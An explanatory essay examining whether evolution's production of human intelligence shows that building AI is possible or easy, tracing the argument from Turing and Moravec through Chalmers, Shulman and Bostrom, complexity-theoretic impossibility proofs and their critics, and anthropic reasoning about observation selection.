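# Evolution as proof that intelligent minds can be built, and whether it shows that building them is easy

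## The argument from evolution and where it came from

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the fact that natural selection, a process with no plan or understanding, produced human intelligence. Proponents conclude that engineers, who have plans and at least some understanding, can probably build machines with the same kind of intelligence. Many add that it will not take long. People have made the argument for fifty years, some carefully and some carelessly. Most of the disagreement is over how much the biological fact can prove.

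### Evolution as a search

Natural selection happens wherever three conditions hold: the members of a population vary, some of them leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit whatever made the difference. The textbook chapter *Natural Selection* uses the example of a population of green and brown beetles. Birds eat more of the green ones, the surviving brown beetles have brown young, and brown spreads through the population. This happens without any beetle wanting anything and without a plan for a well-hidden beetle. The Open University teaches that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for natural selection.

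Biologists and computer scientists often describe evolution as a search. Each new variant is a trial, survival and breeding are the test, and inheritance stores the result, so the next round of trials starts from whatever passed the last one. The search has no foresight. A variant spreads only because of what it does for its bearers now, so a change that would become useful after ten further changes gets no advantage from that future use.

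In the human line, evolution produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve new problems across many unrelated domains. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, emphasized learning when he told CMSWire that the "general" part is whether a system can learn new knowledge in any domain. A chess program's methods, by contrast, let it beat every human player but are of very little use for anything else.

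Human beings are therefore an existence proof of general intelligence, meaning an actual case that shows it is possible. A puzzle from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) illustrates the idea. The puzzle is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The number 81 works, since 8 plus 1 is 9, and 9 times 9 is 81. Anyone shown 81 can be certain that the puzzle has a solution, but does not learn how hard it was to find. (Someone counting up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try.) The number 81 is itself the answer, whereas a brain is a working example without a readable design, so an engineer can study one and still not know what to build.

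### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, used that puzzle while discussing how one might get a machine to think. His test was the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that a machine could play it well with about a billion binary digits of storage. He wanted a faster way to fill that storage than programming by hand, because at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work.

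Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the newborn brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He expected that nobody would get the program right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection.

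He hoped it would go faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can tell much sooner which version is better. The experimenter is also not limited to random changes. If he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of the kind of mutation that would fix it. Later versions of the argument rely on much the same advantages.

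Turing used evolution to describe a method for building a thinking machine, but he did not argue that the method would work because evolution had. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for thinking machines. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but by methods he considered too unorthodox to count as a real success. His plan to build a child machine and then educate it also depends a good deal on a newborn's brain being mostly blank. If the brain carries a great deal of inherited mechanism, then most of the difficulty lies in writing the child program, and starting with the child saves much less work than he hoped.

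### Moravec's "short order" and McCarthy's reply

In May 1976, Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory, turned the comparison into an argument. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) claimed that AI research had been disappointing because computers were about a million times weaker than intelligent nervous systems. Moravec used evolution to show that the rest of the problem need not be as hard as people assumed.

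His evidence was a survey of clever animals. By his account, octopuses and squid come from a line that split from ours when our common ancestor was something like a hydra, with a simple net of nerves. He describes a film in which an octopus spends a long while alternating between probing a corked bowl with a lobster inside and retreating to its lair, then comes out and pulls the cork. Birds do well on difficult learning tasks using forebrain regions that mammals lack. He also cited whales, elephants and apes. Some of the zoology was speculation, including a suggestion that sperm whales and giant squid might fight battles of wits, but the argument depends only on several lineages having become clever separately, which would make it unlikely that cleverness is a fluke.

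Moravec also thought that biological evolution and human technology work by essentially the same process of trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines, though technology runs orders of magnitude faster. Because the number of combinations rises exponentially with the number of parts, his solution was to work in stages. Suppose, for illustration, that a device has twenty parts with two options for each, which makes 1,048,576 combinations. If the job is divided into four sub-assemblies of five parts, there are only 32 combinations to try for each, or 128 in all, plus a few more for fitting the four together. The result will probably be clumsier than the best possible design, but the search is small enough to finish. Moravec believed that evolution had worked this way, through proteins, cells and organs to whole animals, and that this was how lifeless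 matter had turned into a technological civilisation in about two billion years.

All this gave him "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared the situation with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had demonstrated long before people managed it, and concluded that "with enough power anything will fly". He thought electronics could close the millionfold gap in a decade.

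The animals show that intelligence is possible, and they are some evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce it, but they do not support the "short order" part. That timescale comes from the claim about hardware and an assumption that researchers would know how to use the faster machines.

John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory where Moravec worked, challenged that assumption almost at once. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, notes dated 29 May, McCarthy (1976) wrote that he doubted the paper's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that AI's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought the computers of 1976 could already reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, which would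 mean that AI lacked ideas rather than processing power.

McCarthy pointed out that, by Moravec's own estimates of how much computing human vision involves, the laboratory's existing machine could fully process one large picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A slow computer with the right program still gives the right answer eventually, but speed can't make up for not having the program. So if a brute-force method for vision existed and lacked only speed, Moravec could have demonstrated it by leaving the machine running over a weekend. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, which McCarthy called "simply false".

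Moravec had praised networks of neurons partly because nearly all animals have them. McCarthy answered that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", though he allowed that he might have misunderstood and that Moravec was perhaps only comparing neurons with hormones. Applied to the whole evolutionary argument, McCarthy's point means that engineers have more options than evolution had, which helps them. But it also weakens any inference from evolution's record to engineers' prospects, since the two draw on different sets of designs.

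The disagreement was limited. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power, and he said he shared the general optimism.

### Chalmers's two premises

Moravec repeated the argument in later writings. It got a numbered form from David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used it as one of two supports for the claim that there will be human-level AI, the other being the prospect of simulating a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. It has two premises:

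1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban.

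Turing would have recognised the reasoning behind the second premise. Evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligent minds much faster.

Chalmers then listed ways to resist the argument. A superior intelligence or a nonmechanical process might have helped evolution along. Evolution might also have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. To address these possibilities, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck now has to deny the first premise but need not deny the second.

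This tidies the argument, but the first premise is no longer a plain fact of biology. Because it now also rules out extraordinary luck, a defender has to establish it. Unlike the other objections, the one from a complex history still seems to apply to the second premise, because a history can be mechanical and free of miracles and still be too long or too intricate for anyone to repeat.

Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case. In the same paper he conceded that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

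### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, analyzed the argument more thoroughly than anyone before them. They define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Software already far outperformed people in many fields, so they do not expect a machine that is exactly as good as a person at everything.

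They first asked whether engineers should copy evolution's method or only take encouragement from its success. Human evolution implies that an evolutionary search is one way to get intelligence, but not that it is the only way or the easiest. So there are two arguments. In the *argument from problem difficulty*, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is not too hard, and engineers may solve it however they like. In the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, engineers rerun the search on computers with genetic algorithms, which are programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat.

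| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1′ | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same. |
| 2′ | If so, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same. |
| 3′ or 3″ | If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in our past, for any evolutionary process that was non-hard. |
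| 4′ | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long. | No such step. |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long. | Before long, genetic algorithms will give results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence among them. |

Both arguments share the first two premises. Shulman and Bostrom regard 1′ as well established and are willing to grant 4′. The other three, 2′, 3′ and 3″, need further argument.

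They use "non-hard" to mean, roughly, that evolution can reach the result without extraordinary luck. They explain it with two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, workable algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In the other, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Smoothness matters because natural selection favours small immediate improvements, and doesn't favour worse designs just because they could lead to better ones. Nobody knows in advance which scenario describes the space of possible minds.

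The fact that evolution produced us does not by itself show that doing so wasn't very hard, so 2′ does not follow from 1′ alone. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one lucky planet, its inhabitants would look back on the same success, an effect called observation selection. Both versions of the argument use 2′, so a good enough objection to it would defeat both.

The two versions differ from the third step onward. Premise 3″ is about quantities, so one could in principle check it by comparing the computation that evolution used with the computation people can buy. Shulman and Bostrom tried this and concluded that a straightforward simulation of evolution would remain infeasible even after another century of steady growth in computing power, unless engineers found enormous savings whose size nobody could estimate. They doubted that this version would succeed. The fallback is the version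 based on problem difficulty, in which 3′ and 4′ replace the unknown quantity with claims that are easier to support by intuition.

But 3′ has its own difficulty, they argue, because a problem that is non-hard for evolution may still be unmanageable for engineers. One might be optimistic about human problem-solving in general, or about AI researchers' ability to find clever tricks, but that optimism needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Otherwise the argument begs the question by assuming that engineers can solve this kind of problem.

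The conclusion follows only if the hardest problem that engineers can solve in reasonable time is at least as hard as creating human-level intelligence. Facts about octopuses and hominids may help to show how hard human-level intelligence is, but not how capable engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom note that if engineers can solve even the problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution, the evolutionary argument is superfluous, since they would succeed whatever the history of life had been. The argument is therefore useful only to people who think engineers are moderately capable.

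Even a single scale of difficulty is generous to the argument. "Non-hard" describes a result for a process that had an entire planet and several billion years, so something can be non-hard in this sense and still be impractical for anyone with less. Turing's two advantages, quicker judgement and directed changes, are real and count on the other side, but their size is an engineering question that can't be settled by studying evolution.

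The argument is still used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call it "a common argument" for the feasibility of general AI and refer readers to Shulman and Bostrom for the complications. Large language models wrote most of the survey's prose, under human direction.

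### Four claims inside one argument

"Evolution did it, so we can" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them is of quite different kinds.

1. **Minds can be built.** Some arrangement of matter that people could put together would have general intelligence. This is what an existence proof is good for, although a doubter can still say that brains do something no machine could reproduce.
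2. **Evolution found them without extraordinary luck.** This is premise 2′. Biology and the theory of probability both bear on it.
3. **Engineers can afford the search.** Premise 3″ is the strictest form, in which they pay for a rerun of evolution. A looser form allows them any method of search, so long as it is tractable, meaning that they can carry it out with the time, computation and skill that people can actually muster.
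4. **The job is easy once intelligence is understood.** On this view the whole difficulty lies in finding out how minds work, and construction follows without much trouble.

The fourth claim goes well beyond Shulman and Bostrom's premises, in which the strongest claim about engineers is that they would find the task "not extremely difficult". It also differs slightly from Moravec's view. He expected powerful machines and clumsy early successes to come first and the theory to improve afterwards, as he thought had happened with aeroplanes. Still, people can easily come to believe the fourth claim, because "it must be possible" and "it can't be that hard" feel like the same thought.

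A person can believe that intelligent minds can be built without believing that building them is easy. A neuroscientist might be sure that the brain is a physical machine, and so accept that people could in principle build something that does what it does. She might also believe that the brain works by thousands of different mechanisms, which evolution adjusted to one another over hundreds of millions of years, with no short principle behind them. If she is right, engineers who completely understood the brain would still have to make thousands of parts and get them all to work together.

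## Whether minds can be computed or learned at all

The claim that minds can be built is the easiest of the four to defend, because natural selection produced minds from physical parts alone. In *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, Masley (2026) argues that if evolution was unguided, then a blind process built every part of how people think in small steps, with no information added from outside. He also takes physics to be causally closed, which means that only things that follow physical laws can affect the physical world. On this view, if a non-physical mind nudged a neuron, energy or momentum would appear out of nowhere.

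Together, Masley's two reasons imply that any non-physical ingredient used by evolution would have to affect bodies enough for selection to favour the organisms that exploited it, but so little that physicists have never detected it. He finds this combination bizarre. Someone could avoid a contradiction by saying that the ingredient acts only inside brains, where nobody has looked closely enough. But they would then be disputing physics, and would have to explain much more than why computers can't think.

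### From "physical" to "computable"

Even if a mind is a physical thing, a computer can do what a mind does only if there is a program that behaves enough like a mind, the program runs in a reasonable time, and somebody finds it.

These conditions can fail separately. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses similar distinctions to sort the arguments against language models. A task is uncomputable if no program can perform it. It is intractable if programs for it exist but take far too long. It is unlearnable if a fast program exists but nobody could find it from a feasible amount of data. Some sceptics argue instead that thinking isn't computation. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of the arguments are about learning when stated precisely.

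The physicist Roger Penrose proposes that human thought may be a natural process that no Turing machine, and so no ordinary computer, can carry out. He appeals to Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided.

Even that would not show that artificial minds are impossible. Chalmers made this point in a reply to Selmer Bringsjord, who also holds that people can do things no Turing machine can. Chalmers sees little reason to think so. But if people are natural systems and do exceed Turing machines, then nature contains processes that are not computations, and there is no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use them too. The engineers would need a new kind of hardware, which might be very hard to make, but the result would still be an artificial mind.

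Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that even if everything is physical, complexity can under certain conditions make it impossible in principle to explain higher-level facts in physical terms. That would make it harder to design a mind from a theory of the brain, but evolution produced minds without such a theory.

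### Systems that mathematics cannot model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith consider artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. They accept that people are entirely physical and call their position a version of strict materialism. They argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it.

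They distinguish systems whose behaviour people can describe in explicit equations from what they call complex systems. A complex system changes its own character over time, depends on its context, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed space of possible states. A human being in a natural and social environment is such a system. Mathematics can model it partially and for limited purposes, but in their view never well enough to reproduce open-ended dialogue or spontaneous adaptation to something new.

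The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters to show how this can fail. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 0.9, so the typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after a hundred rounds is about $13,000 because a few gamblers win enormous amounts, while a gambler with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents.

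Machine learning fits a program to past examples. The standard guarantee that the program will also work on new examples holds only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings keep changing, so no set of past examples is ever an adequate sample. They also think nobody could ever collect suitable training data for unconscious practical skills.

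This is a good reason to distrust a guarantee, but a method without one may still work. Evolution also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. Natural selection acted only in past environments, which were also non-ergodic, yet it produced a brain that copes with novelty. They could answer that a brain is not an algorithm, but then the changing world no longer explains why machines must fail, because brains face it too.

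Landgrebe and Smith also examine two theoretical arguments for the opposing view. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain to any desired accuracy. They reply that the theorem shows only that suitable network settings exist, not that training will find them. They add that it assumes a fixed function, whereas the demands on an intelligent being keep changing. They are right about the first point, which Turing's number puzzle also illustrates.

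The other argument starts from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system, a conjecture now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers can't simulate quantum systems in his strict sense, so his universal machine is a quantum computer. If the brain is a finite physical system and the principle is true, a quantum computer could simulate a brain to any desired precision.

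Landgrebe and Smith have three answers.

1. The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it. They add that modern physics does not support it, since physicists have only very incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings.
2. To run the simulation, someone would have to know the brain's equations of motion and its starting state. That means some 10<sup>26</sup> particles that all affect one another, and the brain's surroundings as well, since energy and information pass constantly between the two. Nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state.
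3. An exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single history. It would not predict how an open environment will behave.

The first answer is fair, and anyone who argues from the principle has to accept the uncertainty. The second seems decisive against copying a particular brain particle by particle, but evolution produced brains without using their equations, and engineers train networks without writing such equations down. Chalmers remarked to another critic that artificial evolution and machine learning may reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. The third answer sets a standard that people also fail. A person's life is a single history, and she can't forecast an open environment, but she is intelligent. A simulated brain would only need to handle new events as well as she does.

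Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, because even a partial disturbance, such as drug intoxication, impairs the brain. This shows that the parts of a brain depend on one another, but not that a simpler or differently built system couldn't behave intelligently. Similarly, a clock stops when one wheel jams, but clocks with different mechanisms can also keep time.

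### Plotnitsky's objection and Chalmers's centuries

*Introduction* (Awret, 2012), an editor's overview of the replies to Chalmers's argument, reports a related worry from the philosopher and cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. He held that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and concluded that neither brain simulation nor the evolutionary argument gives good reason to expect AI soon. The brain may be too complex to simulate in the relevant time, and the evolutionary process that produced intelligence may also be too complex to reproduce artificially.

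The limit on simulating microphysics matters only if intelligence depends on microphysical detail, and intelligence probably doesn't depend on much of that detail. People can learn to play chess even though no two of them have brains that are identical down to the molecule.

Chalmers answered mostly by pointing to his time frame of "within centuries", which he had chosen partly to make his premises more plausible. He expected that by the end of this century people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and not science.

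Chalmers found the evolutionary half of the objection trickier, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. However, engineers need only some process that also produces an intelligent system, and it can take a different route. It remains possible that intelligence can evolve only through complexity that nobody could replicate within centuries. He had no conclusive argument against this but said it would surprise him. Because of complexity and observation selection, he thought it best to rely mainly on brain simulation and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

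That is a sensible retreat, but it gives very little support to people who expect minds to be built "in short order", because minds would still have been shown to be buildable if the work took three centuries of neuroscience.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Some critics accept everything so far, including that thinking is computation, but deny that anyone could find the right program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that nobody could. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to create a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Ingenia has data with no errors or bias and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. If the task is infeasible even then, they reason, it must be infeasible for real engineers with worse data.

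They define the task, which they call AI-by-Learning, as follows.

1. **Samples.** Ingenia draws pairs from a distribution D. Each pair consists of a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* binary digits, and a behaviour *b* that a person might display in it, also written in binary digits.
2. **A bound on length.** Ingenia must find a program A whose description is no longer than some limit K. The limit stands for the memory available. Ingenia can buy more, but it is always finite.
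3. **Human-like behaviour.** For each situation, people might display any behaviour in a set B<sub>s</sub>, which is part of the set B of all possible behaviours. If B contains 512 behaviours and people might display 8 of them, a program that picks at random is right once in 64 tries.
4. **Success.** The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*):

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(*n*)

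The margin only has to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/*n*<sup>d</sup> for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. With *d* = 2 and situations of 100 digits, one extra success in ten thousand would be enough. The learning method can also be unreliable, as long as it has a non-negligible probability, δ(*n*), of finding such a program.

Van Rooij and colleagues give the name Ingenia Theorem to their result that AI-by-Learning is intractable. In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of *n* = 100 digits, a method that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. This meaning of "tractable" is narrower than "achievable with the time, computation and skill that people can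 muster", though a problem that fits one description often fits the other.

They describe the problem as NP-hard. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that fast. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The claim that AI-by-Learning is intractable depends on this assumption or a closely related one.

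The proof works by reduction, showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another. The other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is not specifically about human beings. A computer receives samples (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single binary digit, and must determine which of two cases holds, with a guarantee that one of them does. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. Telling them apart is hard, even though the cases are so different, because a short program can be very hard to recover from its output. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

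Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, run the method on the samples, and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If a perfect program exists, each run has a fair chance of returning a program that does better than guessing, and she can repeat the run until she almost certainly has one. (If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 runs succeeds is over 99%.) If no short program does better than guessing, every program she gets will fail the test. She can therefore tell which case she is in by testing the best program from all the runs. That would give her a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution, so her fast learning method can't exist.

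Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI produced in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" that will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They extend the result to whole capacities such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because if the pieces were easy to learn, joining them would have to be intractable.

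### Which distribution did they prove it for?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a mismatch between the theorem and the conclusion. (*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had carried the original proof, published his criticism in 2026.) The informal description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. The reduction depends on this broader definition, because the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not come from human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on them, in which case Ingenia could not use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

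Guerzhoy illustrates the mismatch by replacing "human-like AI" throughout the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, but researchers did it in 2012. To show that ImageNet is not an exception, he offers an even simpler task, telling pictures of below-average brightness from brighter ones. This task is obviously learnable, but the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

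The success condition is another reason to think that the formal task may be trivial for actual human behaviour, and that its difficulty comes from distributions that look nothing like that behaviour. A program could ignore the situation and always answer "I don't know", which people might well say in, for instance, one situation out of ten. The chance rate is close to zero, because only a minute fraction of all possible strings of binary digits are things that a person might say. The program would therefore beat chance by nearly ten percentage points and pass, so passing the test is no sign of a mind.

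Human behaviour has a lot of structure (chess players make legal moves, for example), and so do natural scenes, which are hierarchical. Learning methods have inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. The right bias can make a particular problem much easier to learn, although no bias is better than any other on an arbitrary problem. The network that first did well on ImageNet was a convolutional network, a design whose biases suit natural images. Nobody has shown that good biases for human-like intelligence exist or that engineers will find them. But evolution apparently built some into the newborn brain, and a proof of impossibility would have to show why engineers can't do the same.

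Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that, because people can follow a great many algorithms, perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the distributions in the theorem. A person could, in principle, work through a cryptographic hash function, a procedure designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps much. Human working memory is small, so people who carry out long procedures write down the intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. Hiding the steps can make the problem impossible, just as nobody can learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but that has little to do with whether a machine can think. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is worth learning.

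A problem can be hard in the worst case even if many particular cases are easy. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method works for every formula. Many individual formulas are still easy. If every clause has two parts, as in "A or B", then making A false forces B to be true, which may force something else, and a computer can follow the chain until it either satisfies the clauses involved or reaches a contradiction. If both values of a variable lead to contradictions, the formula has no solution. This restricted version, 2-SAT, can be solved in polynomial time. Showing that a given formula is hard therefore requires examining the formula itself, as well as knowing that SAT is NP-hard. Guerzhoy thinks van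 Rooij and colleagues left out the same step with human behaviour.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This hypothesis, that SAT with three-part clauses needs exponential time, was the usual reason for reading "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time". The Ingenia Theorem requires only that NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time, which may still be true because P versus NP is still open.

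Guerzhoy's criticism does not refute the theorem as a result about learning from arbitrary distributions, and he does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AI to be inevitable. Their warning against inferring "bound to happen soon" from "possible in principle" is good and doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Does evolution refute the claim of intractability?

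The theorem proved by van Rooij and colleagues is compatible with the existence of human brains, so the fact that evolution made them does not refute it. The theorem concerns how hard it is to find the program for human thinking, and the researchers allow that every computation in that thinking may be tractable to run. When they require that a theory of cognition describe something realisable, they mean realisable by the thinking creature itself, and explicitly not by scientists.

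Evolution also didn't involve the AI-by-Learning problem, because before there were people, there was no human behaviour to sample. Human intelligence came from selection for survival and reproduction. So the theorem doesn't limit evolution, but for the same reason it doesn't limit engineers who pursue general intelligence without imitating people. Chalmers defines human-level AI by what it can do, as do Shulman and Bostrom, and a machine could meet their definitions while behaving very little like a person.

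Van Rooij and colleagues go beyond their theorem when they write that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable by any method. Evolution is evidence against this broader claim. Guerzhoy argues that the Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, then either that assumption is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He adds that observation selection might account for such an event, but he would sooner doubt the assumption than believe the event happened.

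A third possibility requires neither that P equal NP nor that evolution was lucky. Intractability concerns how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger, and evolution solved one problem of one size. It may have done so through an enormous amount of computation, using a planet's worth of organisms over a few billion years. Engineers who wanted to repeat the search would then need just as much computation, unless they found a more efficient method.

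## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence evolves easily

Evolution's enormous search produced intelligence on Earth, but a search of that size may not be enough on most planets. Evolution may have run on a vast number of worlds and failed to produce intelligence on almost all of them. Anyone asking how easily intelligence evolves would then have to live on one of the few where it succeeded.

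Under Premise 2′ of the evolutionary argument, we were not lucky in this way. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios, Non-hard Intelligence, in which intelligent life is common, and Hard Intelligence, in which it evolves on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Observation selection makes the two look alike from the inside, because in either one observers can find themselves only in places that produced observers.

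Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with echolocation. A civilisation could have arisen on a planet without echolocation, so finding it on Earth is some evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Seeing it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning is suspect for intelligence, because nobody could have found intelligence missing from their own planet.

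### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about what people can learn from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading approaches with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. One person discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

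The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen class, known as the reference class. Suppose the class is everyone God created. Before she learns her room number, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Her discovery therefore favours heads by 100 to 1:

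P(heads | first ten rooms) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the further rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. To apply it, she multiplies the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it whose situation she couldn't tell apart from her own, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before she learns her room number, there are a thousand such observers on tails and ten on heads, so tails is 100 times as likely. After she learns it, there are ten either way, so the odds are even.

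The two rules differ on whether existing at all is evidence for tails. Shulman argues for SIA with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory on heads and a hundred on tails. Anyone who gets a call should strongly suspect tails. One can object that the people in the directory existed before the show and might not have been called, whereas nobody exists beforehand, waiting to be created. Chalmers, replying to Shulman and Bostrom, said he was fairly sympathetic to SIA.

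### One planet in ten or one in a million

Suppose that intelligence arises on either one in ten planets with life (the easy hypothesis) or one in a million (the hard hypothesis), and that the two hypotheses are equally likely before we consider our own existence. Suppose also that there are a trillion planets with life and that all civilisations have about the same number of members. There would then be 100 billion civilisations under the easy hypothesis and a million under the hard one.

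Under SIA, the easy hypothesis is 100,000 times as likely as the hard one, because it implies 100,000 times as many observers. Under SSA, with the members of evolved civilisations as the reference class, the odds stay even, because everyone in that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true.

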